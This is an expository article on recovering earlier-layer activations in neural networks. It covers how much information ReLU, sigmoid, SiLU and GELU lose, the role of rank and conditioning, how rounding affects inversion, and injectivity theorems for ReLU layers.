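# Information loss in ReLU and the recovery of earlier layers in neural networks

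## Layers, activation functions and what it means to run a network backwards

An artificial neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, then applies a simple function, called the activation function, to each result. The outputs are the layer's activations, and they form the input of the next layer. Running a network backwards, or inverting it, means working out the activations of an earlier layer, or the original input, from those of a later layer. How well this works depends a good deal on the activation function. ReLU (rectified linear unit), one of the most popular, replaces every negative number with zero, so −3 and −7 give the same result. The sigmoid never gives two different numbers the same result, so it can be undone with exact arithmetic.

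Haider, Ehler and Balazs (2024) point out in *Injectivity of ReLU layers* that tracing a layer's output back to its source can help explain how a network reached a decision. *MixCon* (2020), by contrast, treats this kind of recovery as a threat to private data and looks for ways to make it harder.

Write x for the n numbers that enter a layer and y for the m numbers that leave it. The layer computes

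y = φ(Wx + b).

Here W is the weight matrix, with m rows and n columns, and b is a list of m constants, the biases. Each row of W holds the weights of one neuron. The neuron's weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias is its pre-activation, z. The layer then applies the activation function φ, a fixed function of one number, to each z separately. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) builds a deep network by repeating this step, usually with no φ in the last layer. φ has to be nonlinear, because if its graph were a straight line, any stack of layers would reduce to a single matrix and a single list of biases.

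Six activation functions matter for what follows.

| Activation function | Formula | Value at z = −1 | Value at z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 | 2 |
| Leaky ReLU | max(z, az), with a between 0 and 1 (here 0.1) | −0.1 | 2 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−z)) | 0.269 | 0.881 |
| Tanh | (e^z − e^(−z))/(e^z + e^(−z)) | −0.762 | 0.964 |
| GELU | z·Φ(z) | −0.159 | 1.954 |
| SiLU | z/(1 + e^(−z)), that is, z times sigmoid(z) | −0.269 | 1.762 |

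GELU comes from *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016). In its formula, Φ(z) is the probability that a random number from the standard normal distribution is at most z. GELU and SiLU look like smoothed versions of ReLU, but both dip below zero and come back up, so each gives the same output for some pairs of different inputs. SiLU often appears inside a larger unit, SwiGLU, which multiplies SiLU's output by a second weighted sum. In *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, Ye (2026) counts SwiGLU among the most popular gated activation functions in large language models.

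The recovery problem is to find the activations of an earlier layer from those of a later one, given all the network's weights, biases and activation functions. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) instead finds unknown weights from observed activations, which is a different problem.

To undo one layer, we invert φ for each neuron to get z, subtract b, and then solve Wx = z − b for x. Applying φ or multiplying by W can lose information. The two losses are independent, and it helps to look at them separately.

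### Injective, surjective and preimage

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs, and surjective if every point of the output space comes from at least one input. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) writes both conditions as logical formulas. A network N is injective if N(x) = y and N(x′) = y together imply x = x′, and surjective if for every y there is some x with N(x) = y. The preimage of an output is the set of all inputs that give it.

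ReLU on a single number is neither injective nor surjective. The preimage of 3 is only 3, the preimage of 0 is zero and every negative number, and the preimage of −1 is empty. *On the Observability and Controllability of Leaky-ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that tanh is injective but not surjective, because its values all lie strictly between −1 and 1. Leaky ReLU is both injective and surjective.

For example, suppose a layer has two inputs, two outputs and zero biases, and its pre-activations are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The input (3, 1) gives pre-activations (4, 2). A ReLU neuron is active when its pre-activation is positive, so both neurons are active. ReLU leaves both values unchanged, and solving x₁ + x₂ = 4 and x₁ − x₂ = 2 recovers the input (3, 1).

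The input (1, 3) has pre-activations (4, −2), which ReLU turns into (4, 0). The 4 gives the equation x₁ + x₂ = 4, but the 0 gives only the inequality x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. The preimage is therefore the half-line of points (x₁, 4 − x₁) with x₁ ≤ 2, so (−50, 54), for example, produces the same output as (1, 3). Leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 would have produced (4, −0.2). Dividing −0.2 by 0.1 recovers the pre-activation −2, and solving the two equations then recovers the input (1, 3).

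Surjectivity matters less when the activations came from the network, since at least one input must then produce them. It starts to matter when someone rounds the activations, adds noise to them or makes up a target, because there may then be no input that produces the result. Froese, Grillo and Skutella observe in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) that a single ReLU layer is never surjective, because its outputs are never negative. No input gives an output of −0.01, for example, even if that value is a 0 with a small error.

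If every layer in a stack is injective, so is the whole stack. Froese and colleagues point out that the converse is false, because a layer only has to keep apart the values that earlier layers can produce. For example, ReLU is not injective, but a sigmoid followed by ReLU is, because the sigmoid's outputs are all positive and ReLU leaves positive values unchanged. But once two inputs have the same activations at some layer, no later layer can separate them unless a skip connection brings in values from before the loss.

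### Rank, null space and the pseudoinverse

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning none is a linear combination of the others. Its null space is the set of input vectors that it sends to zero. If the input vectors have n entries, the null space has n minus the rank dimensions.

The matrix with the single row (1, 1) turns two numbers into their sum, so the inputs (1, 4), (2, 3) and (5, 0) all give 5. These inputs differ by multiples of (1, −1), which make up the matrix's null space. Any m × n matrix W with fewer rows than columns has rank at most m, so its null space has at least n − m dimensions, and adding any vector from the null space to x leaves Wx unchanged. The activation function φ acts only after the matrix, so two inputs with equal pre-activations get equal outputs whatever φ is, and replacing ReLU with a sigmoid would not distinguish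 them.

Extra rows do not guarantee recovery either. A matrix with rows (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) has three outputs for two inputs, but all three depend only on the sum of the inputs. To make the input recoverable, the rows of a linear map must span the whole input space, as Haider and colleagues put it, which is the same as having rank n. Rank m guarantees that Wx = z has at least one solution for every z. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) relies on a local version of this fact and notes that it guarantees the existence of a preimage, not its uniqueness.

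All of this assumes that x can be any list of n real numbers. If the possible inputs are restricted, a matrix with a null space can still give each one a different output. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are digits from 0 to 9 and the matrix has the single row (10, 1), the output 47 can only come from (4, 7). Real data also fill only part of the space, so a layer may be injective on that part even if it is far from injective on the whole space.

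When W has no inverse, the usual substitute is the pseudoinverse. It returns the x for which Wx is closest to the given output in the least-squares sense, or the shortest such x if there are several. This may not be the original input. For example, if both rows of W are (1, 1) and the output is (2, 2), every x with x₁ + x₂ = 2 fits. The pseudoinverse returns (1, 1), even if the original input was (5, −3).

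Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Neural Networks*, use this freedom to generate images that a classifier assigns to a chosen class. They work back from the output layer by layer, using the inverse of the activation function and the pseudoinverse of the weights, and add a random vector from the null space at each layer. They tested this on networks with one, two and six layers, trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. A single layer from 784 pixels to ten class scores has a null space of at least 774 dimensions, so an image can vary in many ways without changing the scores. The generated images scored at least 0.9 for the chosen digit, but those from the networks with two or more layers looked like noise. The aim was to find some input with a given output, which is easier than recovering the original input, so success here is little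 evidence that the original can be recovered.

Even when a matrix has an inverse, small errors in the output can make recovery fail in practice. For example, the matrix W with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.01) maps the input (1, 1) to (2, 2.01), and its inverse, with rows (101, −100) and (−100, 100), maps that back to (1, 1). If an error of 0.01 changes the second output to 2.02, the inverse returns (0, 2) instead. The recovered input is then off by about 1.41, which is 141 times the error in the output.

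The two rows are nearly parallel, so changing the input along (1, −1) barely changes W's output, and the inverse has to magnify that small change to recover the input. Singular values measure this effect. Any matrix acts as a rotation (perhaps with a reflection), then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation, and the singular values are the stretch factors. Here they are about 2.005 and 0.005. The inverse divides by them, so it can magnify an error by up to 1/0.005, or roughly 200. The ratio of the larger singular value to the smaller, about 402, is the condition number, and an inversion with a large condition number is ill-conditioned. Haider and colleagues measure the same thing with frame bounds, which for a matrix of rank n are the squares of its smallest and largest singular values.

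A standard remedy is to treat very small singular values as zero, as Pattichis and colleagues do when the condition number exceeds a limit such as 100. In the example, this method maps the erroneous output (2, 2.02) to about (1.000, 1.005), very close to the true input. However, the input (0, 2) produces exactly (2, 2.02) without error, and the method returns (1.000, 1.005) for that input too. It is more stable because it discards the component of the input along one direction.

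### Three separate questions

Discussions of inverting a network often conflate three questions: whether the output determines the input, whether small errors stay small, and whether the input can be computed in reasonable time. The answers can differ for the same network. With the nearly parallel matrix above, the output determines the input and a few multiplications recover it, but errors grow 200-fold. In the ReLU example with output (4, 0), it is easy to find an input that produces that output, but impossible to tell from the output whether it is the original input.

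A network is injective if different inputs always give different outputs, so that the output determines the input. A proof can establish this for all inputs, and a single pair of inputs with the same output disproves it. Testing samples gives much weaker evidence for injectivity, because ten thousand inputs with ten thousand different outputs do not rule out a collision elsewhere. Computer certification of a particular trained network falls between proof and sampling. *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming* (2023) checks whether a network is invertible in a region around a chosen input and looks for the largest such region. Such checks can take a lot of computation. Froese and colleagues proved that deciding injectivity is coNP-complete even for one ReLU layer, so no algorithm can do it quickly for every layer unless P = NP.

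How much errors can grow depends on the Lipschitz constant of the inverse, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two points. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the forward computation makes an error of size δ and the backward computation adds one of size δ₂, the recovered input is off by at most the Lipschitz constant times δ, plus δ₂. In the paper's toy example, each block multiplies one coordinate by 0.1 and adds a constant. Every block has an exact inverse, but undoing ten of them multiplies a rounding error by ten billion. A proof can bound the worst case for such a network, while measuring reconstruction errors shows what happens at a given numerical precision, but only for the inputs tested.

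This is stricter than Jacques Hadamard's 1902 criteria for a well-posed problem, the textbook standard, which require that a solution exist, be unique and change continuously with the data. The matrix with nearly parallel rows meets all three criteria as long as the matrix can produce the given output, but inverting it with numbers rounded to three digits can still give inaccurate results.

In *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019) use linear programming, a standard method for solving linear equations and inequalities together, to find an input that gives a known output from one ReLU layer. Each positive output gives an equation and each zero gives an inequality, as in the example with (4, 0), and the running time is polynomial in the size of the layer. With more layers, we don't know which hidden neurons were active. The problem would be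 linear again if we did, but k hidden neurons allow up to 2^k patterns of activity. Lei and colleagues proved that for four-layer ReLU networks it is NP-complete to decide whether any input gives a certain output. *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (2023) strengthens this result by showing that the running time must be exponential in the number of inputs, under a common assumption called the strong exponential time hypothesis. Narrow networks can also be hard to invert. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) constructs ReLU networks only three neurons wide for which finding an input with output zero among 2^n candidates amounts to solving an arbitrary logical formula in n variables.

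These worst-case results concern networks constructed to be hard to invert, so they do not establish how hard it is to invert a trained network. Lei and colleagues also prove that inversion is fast, with high probability, when the weights are random and each layer is sufficiently wider than the one before. Timing an algorithm on trained networks gives evidence only about that algorithm on those networks. Even if it runs slowly, a faster method may exist.

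A failed recovery is hard to interpret because the information may be gone, rounding may have obscured it, or the search may have stopped in the wrong place. A successful recovery does not prove that the layer is injective. A method that draws on knowledge of typical inputs can return the right image or sentence even when other inputs give the same output, because those others look like nothing anyone would have fed in.

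## What ReLU, sigmoid and SiLU do to a single number

An activation function acts on each neuron's pre-activation separately, so we can see what it loses by looking at a single number z and its output y. ReLU outputs y = max(0, z), so z = y when y is positive, but when y is 0 we know only that z ≤ 0. In that case, we can sometimes work out z from the outputs of other neurons in the same layer.

### Functions that always rise

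A function that rises everywhere never gives the same output twice. To prove that the sigmoid is such a function, take any two numbers a < b. Then e^(−a) is larger than e^(−b), so 1 + e^(−a) is larger than 1 + e^(−b). Dividing 1 by each reverses the order, so sigmoid(a) < sigmoid(b). The sigmoid is therefore injective on the whole line. A nonzero slope at one point would guarantee an inverse only near that point. For example, z² has slope 2 at z = 1, and the square root undoes it near there, but −1 gives the same output as 1.

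To find the inverse, solve y = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for z:

1/y = 1 + e^(−z)

e^(−z) = (1 − y)/y

z = log(y/(1 − y)),

where log is the natural logarithm. An output of 0.881, for example, gives log(0.881/0.119), which is about 2. The second line also shows which outputs are impossible. The left side is positive for every z, while the right side is negative or zero if y is below 0 or at least 1, and has no value at y = 0. Numbers outside the open interval from 0 to 1 therefore have no preimage.

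Several other activation functions also rise everywhere. Leaky ReLU consists of two rising lines that meet at zero. Tanh is a stretched and shifted sigmoid, 2·sigmoid(2z) − 1. SELU (scaled exponential linear unit) equals about 1.051z for positive z and 1.758(e^z − 1) otherwise, and both pieces rise. Softplus, log(1 + e^z), is a smooth version of ReLU that is never flat.

| Activation function | Possible outputs | Input that gives y |
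|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU with slope a | all numbers | y if y ≥ 0, y/a if y < 0 |
| Sigmoid | between 0 and 1 | log(y/(1 − y)) |
| Tanh | between −1 and 1 | ½·log((1 + y)/(1 − y)) |
| SELU | above −1.758 | y/1.051 if y > 0, log(1 + y/1.758) if y ≤ 0 |
| Softplus | above 0 | log(e^y − 1) |

Softplus produces only positive numbers, so *LU-Net* (2023) replaces it with a mixture, 0.1z + 0.9·log(1 + e^z), which can produce any real number. The slope of this mixture is between 0.1 and 1, so its inverse multiplies small errors by at most 10.

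### SiLU and GELU fall before they rise

SiLU does not rise everywhere. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, give its slope as sigmoid(z)·(1 + z(1 − sigmoid(z))). Since 1 − sigmoid(z) equals 1/(1 + e^z), we can rewrite the slope as

sigmoid(z)·(1 + z + e^z)/(1 + e^z).

SiLU's derivative has the same sign as 1 + z + e^z, because its other factors are all positive. That expression increases from minus infinity to infinity, so it crosses zero exactly once, at z ≈ −1.278. SiLU therefore falls until that point and rises after it. At the crossing e^z equals −(1 + z), and substituting this into SiLU's formula gives a minimum of 1 + z, or about −0.278.

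For very negative z, the sigmoid behaves like e^z, which shrinks much faster than z grows in magnitude. SiLU therefore approaches 0 from below, as *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) notes in its proof that the minimum exists. So every output between −0.278 and 0 has exactly two preimages, one on each side of the minimum. For example, −0.2 comes from about −0.545 and about −2.396. The minimum and every output from 0 upwards have one preimage each, and outputs below the minimum have none.

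The surveys *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) and *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) both incorrectly give SiLU's range as everything above −0.5, although the former also gives the correct minimum of about −0.28. A value such as −0.4 is inside the printed range but has no preimage.

GELU has the same shape. If p(z) is the height of the standard normal curve, GELU's slope is Φ(z) + z·p(z), which is positive for z ≥ 0. For negative z, the slope has the same sign as Φ(z)/p(z) + z, and the derivative of that sum is 2 + z·Φ(z)/p(z). By a standard bound on the normal distribution, Φ(z)/p(z) is less than 1/|z| when z is negative, so the derivative is greater than 1. The sum therefore rises with z and crosses zero once, which means GELU falls until the crossing and rises after it. *Tempo* (Andoorveedu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) puts the crossing at z ≈ −0.75179, where GELU is about −0.170.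 An output of −0.1 can come from an input of about −0.249 or −1.502.

An output of 0 from ReLU could have come from any input z of 0 or less, while an output from SiLU or GELU could have come from at most two inputs. One extra bit, recording which side of the minimum z was on, is enough to choose between them. Andoorveedu and colleagues use this to save memory when training transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Training normally stores both the input and the output of each GELU, but they store only the output and a record of which side the input was on.

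Novikov and Oseledets (2024), in *Inverted Activations*, do the same for SiLU as well, with one bit per value. They point out that this bit could be stored without extra memory. An output minus the function's minimum is never negative, so its sign bit can record which side of the minimum the input was on, although this would need custom code for each kind of block.

Novikov and Oseledets know of no analytic inverse for either function, but SiLU has one if we allow the Lambert W function, which returns w when given we^w. The equation y = z/(1 + e^(−z)) rearranges to (z − y)e^(z−y) = ye^(−y), so

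z = y + W(ye^(−y)).

When its argument is between −1/e and 0, W has two real values, which give the two preimages. For y = −0.2, these values are about −0.345 and −2.196, and adding y to each gives preimages of about −0.545 and −2.396.

The method saved 23–24% of memory on four transformer models. When Novikov and Oseledets fine-tuned BERT, a language model, the training curves with and without the method differed less than the curves from two runs with different random seeds. However, these results are little guide to how accurately the lost input could be recovered, because training needs only the slope of the activation function at that input, and the method approximates only the slope. Recovering the input itself is harder near the minimum, where the curve is flat. An error of 0.0001 in SiLU's output there moves the recovered input by about 0.03 but changes the slope by only about 0.007.

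### Counting the lost bits

Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity is. A number equally likely to take any of N values has an entropy of log₂ N bits. *Information Measures for Deterministic Input-Output Systems* (Geiger and Kubin, 2013) defines the information loss of a function as the average entropy the input still has once the output is known.

Suppose z is an integer from −128 to 127, with all 256 values equally likely, so that its entropy is 8 bits. ReLU leaves the 127 positive values unchanged and maps the other 129 to 0. A positive output determines z exactly, but an output of 0, which occurs with probability 129/256, leaves log₂ 129 ≈ 7.01 bits of uncertainty. The average loss is (129/256) × 7.01, or about 3.53 of the 8 bits.

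Neither the sigmoid nor SiLU loses information on these integers, at least in exact arithmetic. SiLU's outputs for −1, −2 and −3 are −0.269, −0.238 and −0.142, and for more negative integers they keep moving towards 0 without repeating. SiLU also maps about −1.597 to −0.269, but that input is not an integer. How much information a function loses therefore depends on its inputs as well as on the function.

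If z can be any real number, counting bits no longer works, because specifying z exactly takes infinitely many. Geiger and Kubin prove that the information loss is infinite whenever a function maps a continuously distributed input to a single value with positive probability, as ReLU does with 0. To get a useful number, they divide the line into small bins, calculate the fraction of the bin's entropy that is lost, and take the limit as the bins shrink. They call this limit the relative information loss.

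For example, let z be uniform between −1 and 1, with bins of width 2^(−n). There are 2^(n+1) bins, so identifying the one that contains z takes n + 1 bits. A positive ReLU output identifies the bin. An output of 0, which occurs half the time, leaves 2^n equally likely bins, so n bits are lost. On average, ReLU loses n/2 of the n + 1 bits, which is 5 of 11 for n = 10 and 50 of 101 for n = 100. The fraction lost approaches one half as n grows.

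Geiger and Kubin show that if a function is constant on some set of inputs and every other output has finitely many preimages, its relative loss is the probability that the input falls in that set. For ReLU, this is the probability that z ≤ 0. It is also the probability of reconstructing z incorrectly, because an output of 0 could have come from any z ≤ 0 and a guess will almost surely be wrong.

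The measure does not depend on how far apart the inputs with the same output are. ReLU's relative loss is the same whether the negative pre-activations lie between −0.001 and 0 or are spread down to −1,000, although in the first case guessing −0.0005 would never be off by more than 0.0005. Geiger and Kubin point out that rounding a continuous number loses 100% of the information by this measure, however fine the rounding. Every computer rounds, so taken literally, the measure would give a loss of 100% both for ReLU and for a function that returns its input unchanged. For stored numbers, the kind of count used in the integer example is more informative.

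For SiLU and GELU, the relative loss is zero and the ordinary loss is finite. *Information Loss in Static Nonlinearities* (Geiger, Feldbauer and Kubin, 2011) proves that a function made of rising and falling pieces loses exactly the uncertainty that remains, given the output, about which piece the input came from. With two pieces, the loss is at most 1 bit. The absolute value |z| loses the full bit if the distribution of z is symmetric around zero. SiLU loses less, because only its negative outputs are ambiguous. If half the inputs are negative, it loses at most half a bit on average.

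Even when an output is ambiguous, one candidate input is usually more likely. For example, a SiLU output of −0.2 could come from z = −0.545 or z = −2.396. If z follows the standard normal distribution, the relative probability of each candidate is the density of z there divided by the steepness of SiLU, because a flatter stretch of the curve puts more inputs near the same output. This gives about 1.43 for −0.545 and 0.23 for −2.396, so the input was −0.545 with a probability of about 86%. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.58 bits.

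### Does preserving information require invertibility?

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2020) claim in *Are Deep Neural Architectures Losing Information?* that a network preserves as much information as possible about its input if and only if it is invertible, by which they mean one-to-one (injective). They measure this information as mutual information, the amount by which knowing the output reduces the entropy of the input.

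They argue that if several discrete inputs share an output, the output no longer determines the input, and the mutual information falls below its maximum. This is right if those inputs can occur. SiLU gives some pairs of real numbers the same output, but it loses no information on the integers from −128 to 127, because no two of them share an output.

For continuous inputs, the proof shows that smooth invertible functions leave mutual information unchanged, but it does not cover non-invertible functions, and the "only if" half is false by the paper's own measure. The mutual information between a continuous number and itself is infinite. Geiger and Kubin show that it is also infinite between the input and output of a center clipper, a function that sets numbers near zero to 0 and leaves the rest alone. The same argument applies to ReLU as long as z is sometimes positive, so mutual information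 does not distinguish ReLU from a function that changes nothing.

Relative information loss distinguishes ReLU from such a function, but it is zero for SiLU. The entropy that remains in the input once the output is known is the stricter test. It is zero exactly when the function is injective on some set that contains the input with probability 1. The claim is true if this condition replaces invertibility.

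Liu and colleagues also built an invertible network for restoring damaged images, and it removed noise better than the ordinary networks they compared it with. On photographs of faces with medium noise, it scored 31.1 decibels, against 30.6 for the best ordinary network. The networks also differed in other ways, though, and a good denoiser doesn't need to preserve the noise. Liu and colleagues reply that an invertible network can shrink the noise almost to zero instead of discarding it. This is possible in exact arithmetic, but on a computer, rounding may erase differences that small.

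### What rounding does to the sigmoid

Even a single sigmoid has the problem that Behrmann and colleagues describe, an exact inverse that magnifies rounding errors. The slope of its inverse, log(y/(1 − y)), is

1/(y(1 − y)) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z),

and a small error in y becomes an error in z that is larger by this factor. The factor is 4 at z = 0, about 150 at z = 5 and about 22,000 at z = 10. At z = 10 an error of one millionth in the output moves the recovered input by 0.022. If the error is 0.00005 upwards, the output exceeds 1 and has no preimage at all.

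Rounding alone can cause errors of this kind. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so the numbers just below 1 are 2^(−24) apart. A correctly rounded sigmoid returns exactly 1 once the true value is within half that distance, 2^(−25), of 1. This happens when z reaches log(2^25 − 1), or about 17.3, because the distance from sigmoid(z) to 1 is 1/(1 + e^z). The usual 16-bit format has 11 significant binary digits. Bfloat16, another 16-bit format common in deep learning, has only 8 but covers a much wider range of sizes.

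| Format | Significant binary digits | Sigmoid rounds to 1 from | Sigmoid rounds to 0 from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 24 | z ≈ 17.3 | z ≈ −104 |
| 16-bit | 11 | z ≈ 8.3 | z ≈ −17.3 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | z ≈ 6.2 | z ≈ −93 |

The last column assumes that the hardware keeps the smallest numbers its format allows. A program that computes 1/(1 + e^(−z)) directly starts returning 1 at a slightly smaller z, about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, because it first rounds 1 + e^(−z). That sum is just above 1, where the gaps between representable numbers are twice as wide as they are just below 1.

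In bfloat16, sigmoid(z) rounds to exactly 1 for every z above about 6.24, so the preimage of 1 is a half-line, just as it is for ReLU's 0. Rounding also merges smaller inputs. The largest bfloat16 number below 1 is 0.99609375, and sigmoid(z) rounds to it for every z between about 5.13 and 6.24. The inverse returns 5.54 for all of them.

The negative side does much better, although the factor 2 + e^z + e^(−z) is the same for z and −z, because floating-point numbers are packed more densely near 0. Bfloat16 has only 128 numbers from 0.5 up to 1, but about 16,000 between 0 and 0.5. A small number has as many significant digits as a large one, so its rounding error is proportionally smaller.

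At z = 10 in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding can change sigmoid's output by up to 2^(−25), and recovering z multiplies that error by about 22,000, to about 0.0007. At z = −10 the output is 0.0000454, and rounding it changes the recovered z by at most about 0.00000006. Since 1 − sigmoid(z) equals sigmoid(−z), a program could keep the same precision for positive z by storing sigmoid(−z) instead. Tanh loses precision for large inputs of either sign, because it approaches −1 on the left and 1 on the right. In 32-bit arithmetic it rounds to exactly −1 or 1 once z is about 9 away from zero.

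### Leaky ReLU with a very small slope

*Reversible designs for extreme memory cost reduction of CNN training* (2019) gives two conditions for an invertible activation function. It should be bijective, and it should not saturate (flatten out for large inputs, as the sigmoid does). Leaky ReLU meets both conditions. If its slope on the negative side is a, its inverse multiplies errors on that side by 1/a, however negative the input is. For a slope of 0.01, the factor is 100. The sigmoid's inverse multiplies errors by more than 100 when the sigmoid's input z is more than about 4.6 from zero.

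Pattichis and colleagues warn that inverting leaky ReLU can be unstable when a layer has both positive and negative outputs. The inverse leaves errors in the positive outputs unchanged but multiplies errors in the negative outputs by 1/a, so the condition number is 1/a. They give the same warning about SELU at large negative inputs, where the curve flattens. At z = −10, SELU's inverse multiplies errors by about 12,500.

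*Reversible designs for extreme memory cost reduction of CNN training* works out how much the signal-to-noise ratio suffers. It assumes that half the signal is negative, that the noise is equally strong on both sides, and that it is too weak to change any signs. Inverting one leaky ReLU then multiplies the ratio of signal power to noise power by

4/((1 + a²)(1 + 1/a²)).

This is 0.64 for a slope of 0.5, about 0.04 for 0.1, and about 0.0004 for 0.01, a 2,500-fold deterioration. A slope near 1 would avoid the problem but make the network nearly linear.

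Even so, *In-Place Activated BatchNorm for Memory-Optimized Training of DNNs* (Rota Bulò, Porzi and Kontschieder, 2017) reports successfully training large image classifiers while inverting leaky ReLUs with a slope of 0.01. The method replaces ReLU because it has to recover the activation function's input from its output. It probably worked because each inversion started from a stored output, so the only error came from rounding that output. When working back through many layers, each inversion instead starts from a value that already contains the errors of the previous inversions.

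The same distinction applies to leaky ReLU with an extremely small slope, such as one billionth, which turns −3 into −0.000000003. A 32-bit floating-point number can store this value to about seven significant digits, so dividing by the slope recovers −3 almost exactly. But the next layer adds its inputs together. If another term in the sum is 1, the result in 32-bit arithmetic is exactly 1, the same as if ReLU had replaced the −3 with zero.

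## Proofs about one layer and the extra neurons that make recovery possible

In a layer with two inputs, three outputs, zero biases and the weight rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the input (1, −2) produces the pre-activations 1, −2 and −1. If the activation function is the sigmoid, the outputs are 0.731, 0.119 and 0.269, and inverting the sigmoid recovers 1, −2 and −1. This gives three equations in two unknowns: x₁ = 1, x₂ = −2 and x₁ + x₂ = −1. Least squares returns (1, −2), which satisfies all three.

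With SiLU, the outputs are 0.731, −0.238 and −0.269. The first can only come from 1, but the second could come from −2 or about −0.736, and the third from −1 or about −1.597, which gives four candidate lists of pre-activations. The third pre-activation must be the sum of the first two, so only (1, −2, −1) is possible. Recovery can still fail for other inputs to the same layer. SiLU turns both −0.545 and −2.396 into about −0.2, so the inputs (−0.545, −2.396) and (−2.396, −0.545), which have the same sum, both give about (−0.2, −0.2, −0.148).

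With ReLU, the outputs are 1, 0 and 0. These give one equation, x₁ = 1, and two inequalities, x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, so the preimage is the half-line x₁ = 1, x₂ ≤ −1. The third neuron rules out the inputs with x₁ = 1 and −1 < x₂ ≤ 0, but infinitely many remain.

### Extra rows and noise

A layer with more outputs than inputs is overdetermined. If its activation function is injective, n linearly independent rows of the weight matrix W determine the n-dimensional input. The other rows are redundant, but they still help if the pre-activations contain errors. Suppose each pre-activation has an independent random error with mean zero and variance σ². With only the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), the expected squared distance between the recovered input and the true one is 2σ². Adding the row (1, 1) lowers it to 1.33σ². In general, this expected squared distance is σ² times the sum of 1/s² over the singular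 values s of W, so one very small singular value can make the error very large.

If the weights are independent standard normal numbers (Gaussian weights), the average over all such matrices is

σ² · n/(m − n − 1),

provided m is at least n + 2. To see why, consider one coordinate of the input. The variance of its error is σ² divided by the squared length of the part of its column in W that is perpendicular to all the other columns. This squared length is a sum of m − n + 1 squared standard normal numbers, and the average of 1 over such a sum is 1/(m − n − 1). Adding up the n coordinates gives the formula.

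For n = 100, the expected squared error is infinite with 100 or 101 outputs, because nearly singular matrices are too common. It is 100σ² with 102 outputs, 1.01σ² with 200, 0.33σ² with 400 and 0.11σ² with 1,000, so the first few extra outputs help far more than later ones.

The formula assumes errors of equal size in the pre-activations. If the errors are in the outputs of a sigmoid layer, inverting the sigmoid magnifies them most for neurons with pre-activations far from zero. Least squares then works better if it gives those neurons less weight.

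*A Graph Sufficiency Perspective for Neural Networks* (2025) calls a layer's output statistically sufficient if it keeps all the information that the input carries about the quantity to predict. A sigmoid never destroys sufficiency, but ReLU can. The paper also proves that random ReLU neurons recover all the information in the limit, as their number grows. The result doesn't give the number of neurons that a layer of a certain size needs.

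### The spanning theorem

In *Globally Injective ReLU Networks*, Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2021) show that a ReLU layer with zero biases is injective if and only if, for every input x, the rows of the weight matrix whose pre-activations are positive or zero span the input space. At most inputs no pre-activation is exactly zero, so these are the rows of the active neurons.

To see that the condition is necessary, suppose that at some x these rows do not span the space. Then some direction is perpendicular to all of them, and moving x a little in that direction does not change their pre-activations. The other pre-activations are negative and stay negative if the step is small enough, so the output does not change and the layer is not injective. In the example with input (1, −2), only the row (1, 0) is active, and the perpendicular direction is (0, 1), the direction of the half-line.

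The condition is also sufficient. Suppose it holds and two inputs a and b give the same output. If a row's pre-activation is positive at the midpoint of a and b, it is positive at a or at b. Since the outputs are equal, it must have the same positive value at both. If the pre-activation is zero at the midpoint, its values at a and b are t and −t, and ReLU gives these the same output only if t = 0. In both cases, the row has the same pre-activation at a and b. By the condition, the rows whose pre-activation is positive or zero at the midpoint span the space, so a = b.

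### Why a ReLU layer needs 2n outputs

The theorem implies that m must be at least 2n. For an input x at which no pre-activation is zero, every pre-activation has the opposite sign at −x, so no neuron is active at both inputs. At least n neurons must be active at each.

Three rows in the plane, 120 degrees apart, are therefore too few to recover every input. If the rows are (0, 1), (−0.866, −0.5) and (0.866, −0.5), only the first neuron is active at the input (0, 1), and every point on the segment from (−0.577, 1) to (0.577, 1) gives the same output, (1, 0, 0).

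A layer with exactly 2n outputs can be injective. One example uses the n rows of an invertible matrix B as weights, followed by the same rows with their signs reversed. For any input, either each row or its negative has a pre-activation of at least zero, so there are always n independent rows whose pre-activations ReLU leaves unchanged. Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, subtracting the second half of the outputs from the first gives Bx, and applying the inverse of B gives x. The same subtraction works for SiLU and GELU. SiLU satisfies SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z because sigmoid(z) + sigmoid(−z) = 1, and GELU satisfies the same equation because Φ(z) + Φ(−z) = 1.

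Puthawala and colleagues prove that a layer with exactly 2n rows is injective only if every row has a partner that points in exactly the opposite direction, though the partner may be longer or shorter. A tiny change to one row can therefore make the layer non-injective. For example, if the rows are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the third changes to (−1, 0.01), then the inputs (−0.001, −1) and (−0.009, −1) both give (0, 0, 0, 1). However, for inputs with x₂ = −1, the ambiguity in x₁ is never more than 0.01. Injectivity is a yes-or-no property, so it does not distinguish this layer from one that loses almost all information about its input.

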